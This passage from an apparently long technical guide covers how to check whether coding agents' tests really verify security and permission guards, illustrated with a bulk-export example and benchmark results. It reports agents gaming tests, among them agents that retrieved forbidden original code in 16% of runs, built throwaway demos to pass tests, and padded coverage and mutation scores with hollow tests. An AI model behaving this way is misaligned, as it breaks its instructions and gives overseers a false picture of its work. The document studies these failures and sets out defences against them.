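For example, a vulnerability in Keras, a machine-learning library, allowed code hidden in a saved model to run when the file was loaded, even in safe mode. The developers' test required an error containing the words "arbitrary code execution", so two secure solutions by coding agents failed it. One refused the file with a different message, and the other used a restricted loader that could not run the hidden code. AuraForge's tests loaded a file containing code that would set a flag, then checked whether the flag was set, and both solutions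 passed.

Failures caused by imports or setup must not count as detection. Suppose the repair adds a function called `check_owner`, and the security test imports it. The import fails on the flawed version and succeeds on the repaired one, so the test gives the required results even if it asserts nothing. AuraForge therefore ignores import, setup and connection errors, as well as timeouts caused by the test environment. If the flaw itself makes the program hang, the test must set a time limit and report the hang as a failed assertion. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* adds that a suite must fail if it cannot run, because a skipped test could be mistaken for a successful one.

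Finally, whoever wrote a test should not also judge it. AuraForge keeps only the test files that the agent added and discards any change to files that the official repair touches. It then runs the tests on the flawed and repaired versions in fresh environments that the agent does not control. It accepts a suite if both runs finish without test errors and at least one test fails on the flawed version but passes on the repaired one.

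### Faulty tests that pass the check

A test that searches the source code for `may_read(user, doc)` also passes the vulnerable/fixed check, because the text is missing from the flawed version and present in the repaired one. *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, which had inherited many such tests, catches them with another version, in which the program keeps the flaw but contains every line of the repair as a comment:

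```python
        # if may_read(user, doc):
        out.append(render(doc, fmt))
```

This program behaves like the flawed one, so the security test must fail.

The researchers had a coding agent write new functional and security tests for 226 public vulnerabilities. For 215 of them, the tests gave all four required results. Five security experts then reviewed every suite and widened those whose attacks or functional tests were too narrow.

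Wang and colleagues measured how test suites behave on code other than the original pair of versions. Two coding agents wrote 2,450 working solutions to 347 tasks, and the researchers checked each solution with both the developers' security tests and AuraForge's.

| | Developers' tests | AuraForge's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable solutions rejected, of 1,815 | 98.3% | 98.6% |
| Secure solutions wrongly rejected, of 635 | 16.7% | 2.8% |

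The two suites agreed on 2,271 solutions, and the researchers assumed the shared result was correct. For the other 179, a language model attacked each solution and classified it as secure or insecure. The researchers checked 33 of these classifications by hand and overturned two. Because this method cannot reveal a vulnerability that both suites miss, the first row is probably too favourable to both.

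The developers' suites made 106 wrong rejections, 68 of them because a test required a detail of the official repair. AuraForge's suites made 18, 4 of them for that reason. In a separate reading of the suites, 87% of AuraForge's mainly checked that the attack had no effect, compared with 48% of the developers'.

Both kinds of suite also accepted some vulnerable code. AuraForge's tests did so 25 times, and in 14 of those cases the test could not observe the vulnerable behaviour. One test replaced the program's web client with a mock that never followed a redirect, although the flaw was in how the program followed redirects. The developers' tests accepted vulnerable code 30 times, in 23 cases because they tried only one input or one route through the code.

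Sentry, an error-monitoring service, had a flaw in a guard much like `may_read`. When somebody signs in through their company and their email matches an existing account, Sentry asks for confirmation before linking the two. Only the account's owner should be able to confirm, but the flawed version never checked who was confirming. The developers' test tries to confirm while logged out. Four agent solutions block that attempt but let any logged-in user confirm, so an attacker could still take over the account. All four passed the developers' test but failed AuraForge's tests, one of which logs in as a different user.

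Both suites gave the right results on Sentry's own flawed and repaired versions, so Wang and colleagues call their acceptance check "necessary rather than sufficient".

The web test for the export is also narrow. Bob requests only one document, so the test would miss the faulty rewrite that checks only the first document in each request. A team can look for such gaps by running its security tests on several flawed versions of the code, including incomplete fixes that block only the original attack.

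### Insecure code that passes functional tests

Benchmarks that grade agents with hidden security tests show how much functional tests alone can miss. Zhao, Wang and colleagues built one such benchmark, SusVibes, with 186 tasks from 100 Python projects. Each task starts from a real vulnerability that the project's developers later fixed. The researchers take the code from before the fix, remove the affected feature and ask an agent to write it again. The request describes what the feature should do but not the vulnerability. In the main experiment, the agents also received a general reminder to follow good security practice.

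SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, passed the functional tests on 57.0% of tasks, the highest rate of any agent. It passed both the functional and security tests on only 11.8%, so about four in five of its working solutions failed the security tests.

In one task, an agent rebuilt the code that restores a user's login session from a browser cookie. The code read the session's creation time and maximum age but never checked whether the session had expired, so someone who had copied a cookie months earlier could still use it to log in. Ordinary tests with fresh cookies would not reveal this.

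Newer models produce more working code, but most of it is still insecure:

| Benchmark | Model | Passes functional tests | Passes functional and security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 21.5% |
| *Last Secure Code Benchmark* | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% |

On SusVibes, the share of working solutions that were insecure fell only from 79% to 75%. The two runs used different agent software, and Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* suggests that scores on this benchmark are uncertain by 2 to 3 points, but the gap between working and secure code is far larger. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agent's solutions on a separate benchmark were both correct and secure in 23.8% of cases.

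Faulty security tests could exaggerate the problem by rejecting secure code. Five software engineers reviewed SusVibes' tests and found that 6.5% were tied to the original repair. The researchers then had tests revised and cut the benchmark from 200 tasks to 186. If the remaining tests reject secure code as often as the developers' Python tests did in the AuraForge study (12.8%), correcting for that would raise GPT-5.6 Sol's result from 21.5% to about 25% at most.

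Cheating can push scores in the other direction. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs in which agents could still reach the project's version history and the internet. The instructions prohibited looking up the original code, but agents obtained it in 16% of the runs. The researchers restricted this access for the results in the table.

Permission checks were among the weaker areas in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. Six models produced working, secure code in 18.3% of attempts at access-control tasks, compared with 34.3% for memory safety. The researchers suggest that careful programmers routinely include bounds checks, whereas the code doesn't reveal who may read a document. The benchmark's task descriptions never mention security. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol's overall rate of working, secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its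 functional pass rate fell by only 1.5 points. More than half of the tasks still lacked a working, secure solution.

*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, the source of the earlier example in which an agent left a dangerous command in place, examined how insecure repairs get through. Seven agent systems, all using the older model GPT-4o-mini, attempted 150 Python tasks and produced 1,030 valid runs. The researchers kept solutions that passed the available functional checks but raised a warning from a security scanner or scored highly on a list of risky code patterns. Of these 252 candidates, they confirmed 170 as insecure by reading them. They sorted the confirmed cases into three categories:

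| Category | Cases | What the agent did | A comparable fault in the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | Left out a necessary protection | Never calls `may_read` |
| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | Added a new vulnerability | Adds a debugging page that lists every document |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | Wrote an incomplete protection | Checks only the first document |

Some of the systems had a reviewer agent, but it rarely flagged the problem in the confirmed cases. An incomplete protection may be the hardest of the three to notice, because a reviewer looking for a check will find one.

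The percentages describe only the confirmed cases. They do not measure how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers chose some tasks to find particular kinds of failure. The researchers also ran no attacks, so the evidence that each case is exploitable is weaker than in the benchmarks. Some functional checks were basic, such as whether the program's imports worked, so passing them sometimes showed little about whether the program worked as intended.

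### Whether the agents' own tests missed the flaw

These results show, more broadly, that code can pass functional tests and still be insecure. Developers or researchers wrote the benchmarks' tests, not the agent that wrote the code, so the pass rates don't measure how often a model's own tests miss a guard.

Some case studies in *Last Secure Code Benchmark* come closer because they describe what agents checked before submitting their work. Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports configuration files and wrote 33 checks for it. One of its trial runs exposed a problem with corrupt archives, and Kimi-K3 fixed the problem, but none of the checks used a malicious file. The finished service passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because an uploaded file could make the server run code.

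In another task, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a function that fetches files for users. It tried the function only on files in the folder that the server was allowed to read, so these trials could not reveal that the function would read any file on the server, including the system's list of user accounts.

Claude Fable 5 wrote a secure version of a service that runs system commands. The service passed arguments separately so that a user could not insert extra commands, and all three hidden security tests passed. But before submitting the code, the agent checked only that it compiled. As with the original export, the protection worked but the agent had no test for it.

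The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they give no indication of how common the pattern is.

### When no flawed version exists

A new feature such as the bulk export has no vulnerability record or earlier repair, so the team can make a flawed version by removing the guard, as in mutant M4, and then look for the same four results. This is stricter than killing the mutant, which any failing test can do. The web test has to fail at the assertion about Bob, and T1 to T3 have to pass.

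If someone makes the flawed version by deleting only the line `if may_read(user, doc):`, the next line has the wrong indentation and Python cannot load the file. Every test then fails, and a simple script might record this as a detected flaw. But the failures of T1 to T3 show that the program itself is broken, so the result is meaningless.

Deliberately removing a guard simulates only one way the protection could fail. Records of vulnerabilities in similar features can suggest others. For example, if the page that displays single documents once leaked locked documents, the team should test the export for the same flaw.

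The check also assumes that the supposedly correct version is correct. If `may_read` lacks the lock check, the sound test for R2 fails on both versions, so someone has to compare any test that fails on both with the written policy before discarding it.

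## Deciding whether to merge: the checks in order

The checks range from reading a few lines of a test file to having a second agent write its own tests. A team should start with the checks that take the least effort and return the change to its author as soon as one reveals a gap. Passing a check only justifies moving on to the next one.

| Step | Cost | Return the change if | The export with T1 to T3 |
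|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the obligations on the paths the change affects | A person's time, mostly when a path is new | Nobody can say what the program should refuse | A1, R1 and R2 |
| 2. Read the tests' setup and assertions | Minutes | No test matches a refusal obligation | Nothing for R1 or R2 |
| 3. Run the suite once, recording coverage and the guard's results | One test run | The tests miss an obligation, or an added line on a protected path | 8 of 8 lines, 1 of 3 obligations |
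| 4. Run the guard mutants | One short run per mutant | A mutant survives and is not equivalent | All three survive |
| 5. Run tests that the change's author has not seen | A second test writer and one run | A test fails and the requirement supports the test | Not needed yet |
| 6. Have a person compare the expected results with the policy | A few results to read | An expected result contradicts the policy | Not needed yet |

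If step 1 shows that the change affects no protected path, ordinary review is enough. If the change repairs a known flaw, step 4 should also include running the tests on the flawed version. Step 2 alone will stop many changes, since Dipongkor and colleagues found that half of the agents' pull requests that changed program code changed no tests. Some of these may still pass step 2 because an older test already meets the obligation.

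The export stops at step 2. The table shows what steps 3 and 4 would have added.

### Adding the missing tests

Suppose the reviewer returns the change and the agent adds T4, in which a stranger requests Alice's unlocked document:

```python
def test_t4():
    assert export_many(bob, [alice_doc.id]) == []
```

T4 brings branch coverage of `export_many` to 6 of 6 and kills M4, the mutant that ignores the guard. But the agent could have achieved both results with a mock:

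```python
@patch("exports.may_read", return_value=False)
def test_t4_mocked(guard):
    assert export_many(bob, [alice_doc.id]) == []
```

This version takes the same branch, and it fails on M4 because M4 changes `export_many` to export the document without calling the mock. Unlike the real T4, however, it still passes if someone deletes the ownership condition inside `may_read`. Whether the mocked test catches a mutant also depends on which function the mutant changes, so a mutant that makes `may_read` return `True` would survive.

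The real T4 still misses the deletion of `and not doc.locked`. T5, in which an owner requests her own locked document, catches it:

```python
def test_t5():
    assert export_many(alice, [locked_doc.id]) == []
```

| Tests | Branch outcomes | M1 to M6 killed | Condition outcomes in `may_read` | Obligations reached | Guard mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 to T3 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
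| T1 to T3 and the mocked T4 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 3/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| T1 to T3 and the real T4 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 4/6 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| T1 to T3, the real T4 and T5 | 6/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

The second and third columns contain the numbers a team is most likely to have, and they are the same in the last three rows.

The suite also needs a test in which Alice asks for her own document and then Bob's in a single request, to catch the rewrite that checks only the first document. If users reach the export through a web page, at least one refusal test should start from that page.

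The team should not merge the change with T1 to T3 alone, even though the code is correct. It can merge once T4, T5 and those additional tests pass and the tests from step 5 reveal nothing new. Someone should record as an open question whether administrators should be able to read locked documents, but this need not delay the merge because it concerns the existing guard.

### When an agent is told to raise the numbers

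Agents are good at raising coverage and mutation scores. *Testuary* (Kammler and Sobania, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes 25 separate test suites for a Python file. The system merges them, then has agents work on the uncovered branches and surviving mutants. On 45 files, average line and branch coverage exceeded 99.9%, and the average mutation score was 98.6%.

The system needs a filter against tests that compare the program's source code with a saved copy. Such a test fails on every mutant without checking any behaviour. Without that filter, an agent could fill every column of the table above by adding two tests to T1 to T3:

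```python
def test_requests():
    assert isinstance(export_many(bob, [alice_doc.id]), list)
    assert isinstance(export_many(alice, [locked_doc.id]), list)

def test_source():
    assert inspect.getsource(exports) == SAVED_EXPORTS
    assert inspect.getsource(permissions) == SAVED_PERMISSIONS
```

The `permissions` module contains `may_read`. The first test reaches R1 and R2 but accepts any list. The second kills every mutant, but it also fails whenever a developer renames a variable, so developers would soon update the saved copy without asking why it failed.

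Removing redundant tests can also do harm. Testuary keeps the fastest set of tests that preserves the covered lines, branches and killed mutants of the file under test. For `export_many`, that rule would keep only one of T4 and T5, because both take the refusal branch and kill M4. To keep both tests, the tool would also have to preserve obligations.

A high mutation score is less informative if the test writer has seen the mutants. In *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the original tests caught 61% of 1,688 faulty solutions. After agents received the solutions those tests had missed and wrote new tests for them, the share caught rose to 96%. The researchers audited the new tests and rejected any that depended on the program's internal names.

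*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) had agents write test suites for 165 applications from written specifications, with the mutants hidden from them. Each mutant broke a single requirement. The best agent, using Claude Opus 5, killed 55.5% of the mutants, although 96% of its tests were valid. Agents that write valid tests can therefore still miss many requirements. Giving agents a working copy of the program did not raise the scores. The tasks and mutants differ from those in the other two studies, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of hiding the mutants.

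One of the missed faults resembles the faulty bulk export. The specification allowed a command to take several files, and the mutant ignored the second, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one. A team could therefore show the test writer M4 but not the rewrite that checks only the first document, which it would save for the final run.

The case for hiding the final tests from an agent is strongest when that agent also writes the code. In *SpecBench*, every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, which checked features one at a time, but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. More attempts did not reliably close the gap.

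Telling an agent not to treat the tests as its goal offers limited protection. In *Building to the Test*, a study in which agents put tested behaviour in a throwaway demo, two of the three GPT-5.5 runs with this instruction still left most of the audited library features unused. The researchers confirmed this by replacing library functions with empty ones. In one run without the instruction, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the replacement, whereas 12 of the 29 failed in a run whose demo used the library.

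The Claude agent also did less unmeasured work when it had access to the tests. It wrote no test files of its own in the six runs with access, compared with 10 or 11 in each of the three runs without it.

Naming a testing technique in the instructions is a weak control as well. An agent told to use mutation testing may alter a line or two and then write the tests it would have written anyway. An agent told to use random inputs may generate document numbers that don't exist, so no request reaches the guard. It is safer to give the agent the exact requests in R1 and R2 and then check the result.

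The agent should not be able to edit the list of obligations, the guard mutants or the settings of the final run. If an obligation looks wrong, the agent can flag it in the pull request for a person to decide.

### Attacking a suite with plausible wrong repairs

Guard mutants are crude faults, and real mistakes are often more plausible. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used such mistakes to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues in Python projects. Their method has four steps:

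1. A model writes tests from the issue and the developers' repair, then rewrites any that depend on incidental details of that repair.
2. Program slicing finds the lines that affect the repair or depend on it, and the model writes tests for those not yet covered.
3. The model writes wrong repairs that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each one is relevant and really behaves differently from the correct repair.
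4. The model writes new tests against the wrong repairs that still pass. If a harmless variant fails, the model loosens the test responsible.

The researchers then reran 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents, all of which had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%.

Tests against wrong repairs accounted for most of the improvement over the first set of new tests. The first set rejected at least one accepted patch on 190 of the 500 issues. Adding tests for uncovered lines raised the number to 198, and adding tests against wrong repairs raised it to 251.

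One rejected patch concerned a permission check in Django's administration pages. The "Save as new" button creates a copy of a record, so it should appear for users who may add records. The agent's patch also required permission to change records, which made the check too strict. The original tests missed this because they never tried a user who could add and view records but not change them. The suite lacked an acceptance obligation, which is a test that the check allows a user it should allow.

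Some of the new tests were too strict. The researchers inspected all 500 issues by hand and found 53 with tests that required details of the official repair. They corrected those tests before reporting the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 issues reduces the figure to 15.2%.

SWE-ABS also depends on a known correct repair, which a new feature doesn't have. Its slicing stays within the changed function or class, so it would not follow the export into `may_read`. A team can still use its third step by asking a model for wrong versions of `export_many` that pass T1 to T5.

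*TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) creates tests after a solution is written, to find faults specific to that solution. An agent turns the task into a checklist, finds branches of the solution that no test runs, and writes tests for suspected faults. Each test must pass on the reference solution and fail on the one under review. A second agent rejects tests that check for anything the task doesn't require. Of 4,487 solutions that had passed five benchmarks, 1,545 (34.4%) violated a requirement.

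### A proposal for independent assurance

Sion and April, whose study found that a model left correct code untested, propose organising these checks around three separate roles. The builder writes the program, the verifier produces evidence about it, and a person decides whether the evidence is sufficient.

Before any code exists, the person approves a "Verification Contract", which lists what the team must demonstrate before release. In the paper's example, which closely matches the document store, no request by one user may return another user's document, whether through a direct link, a list, a search or an export. The contract also requires the tests to kill every mutant of an authorization check.

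The verifier first writes tests from the specification and the program's public interface. After those tests are final, it reads the code and adds tests for surviving mutants. When a test fails, the builder learns the input, the observed behaviour and the guarantee it violates, but never sees the test. The final report lists what the verifier could not check.

The experiment tested only part of this proposal, because the verifiers worked directly from specifications and nobody wrote contracts or reports. A verifier using the builder's model in a fresh conversation detected 95.4% of the planted faults on average, versus 85.1% for the builder's own tests. It detected 11 of the 46 faults more often than the builder's tests did, one less often, and 34 equally often. A verifier using another company's model also averaged 85.1%, but the study compared only one pair of models, so the gap between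 the two verifiers could be due to a difference in the models' ability.

The example contract includes an open question about whether an administrator may read every document. None of the verifiers in the study raised it. An agent can draft a list of obligations, but it may not notice that a rule is missing.

### False alarms and costs

Using independent tests to block merges automatically is risky. In the same study, every finished program was correct, yet the two-phase verifier's raw results would have blocked 14 of 15. Much of this came from a bug in the researchers' own software, which ran tests without their required arguments. With the bug fixed, the results would still have blocked 8 of 15. Only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were wrong, but one wrong test is enough to block a program. Because every program was correct, the study could not measure how often the tests would block a faulty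 one.

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much filtering such tests can need. The researchers had agents write tests for programming-contest problems, then ran the tests on 20,375 submissions that the official tests had accepted. One agent's tests produced 729 repeatable failures. The researchers withdrew 125 because the expected output was doubtful and 15 because of rounding, leaving 589 faulty submissions.

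They confirmed 906 across all five agents, but discarded 1,094 others because the only inputs that caused failures broke the problem's rules. A test of the export can also use an invalid input, such as a document without an owner when the store never creates ownerless documents.

Meta tried a lighter form of human confirmation. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated tests that passed on the old version of a program and failed on a proposed change, concentrating on changes that a model had rated high-risk. Automated assessors reduced the number of test failures people had to review by about 70%. The researchers then contacted engineers about 41 test failures. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures.

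Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm because all they had to decide from the message was whether the change in behaviour was intended. For the rewrite that drops `may_read`, the question would be whether Bob should now be able to export Alice's document, and anyone who knows the product can answer that without reading a test.

Costs are modest but vary widely. SWE-ABS took about $2.50 and 18.5 minutes per issue. In TestSuiteBench, Claude Opus 5's suites cost $10.56 per application, while GPT-6 Astra's cost $2.18 and killed 50.1% of the mutants, about five percentage points less than Claude Opus 5's. The two-phase verifier in Sion and April's study used about 126,000 tokens per run. Steps 2 to 4 can run without a model, so it makes sense to reserve the paid checks for changes that pass those steps.

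Reusing tests also lowers the cost. In a cheaper version of TESTJACK, the agent audits a random sample of the solutions to a task and runs the resulting tests on the rest. On three benchmarks, this version found 72.4% of the faulty solutions for 15.4% of the cost. A team can likewise keep T4 and T5 and run them on every later change to the export.

### Where to spend human review

People alone do little of the recorded review of agents' work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories. Fewer than two in five had any recorded review, and of those that did, 59% were reviewed only by agents and 10% only by people. Maintainers may have read some changes without leaving a comment. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review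 for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

A person's time is therefore best spent on questions that neither the code nor a test run can settle. The first is whether the obligations are right. Someone should decide this before the agent starts, because an error in the obligations carries over into the tests, the guard mutants and the final run. The list of obligations is also short, and Sion and April point out that a contract grows with the number of requirements rather than the amount of code.

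The next checks are for surviving guard mutants and failures that the builder disputes. Reviewers should see the request and both results, because they can't judge a case from the word "blocked" alone.

The reviewer can leave reading every generated test closely until last. For the export, the reviewer needs to confirm the expected results for A1, R1, R2 and the mixed request, and check that their tests run the real guard.
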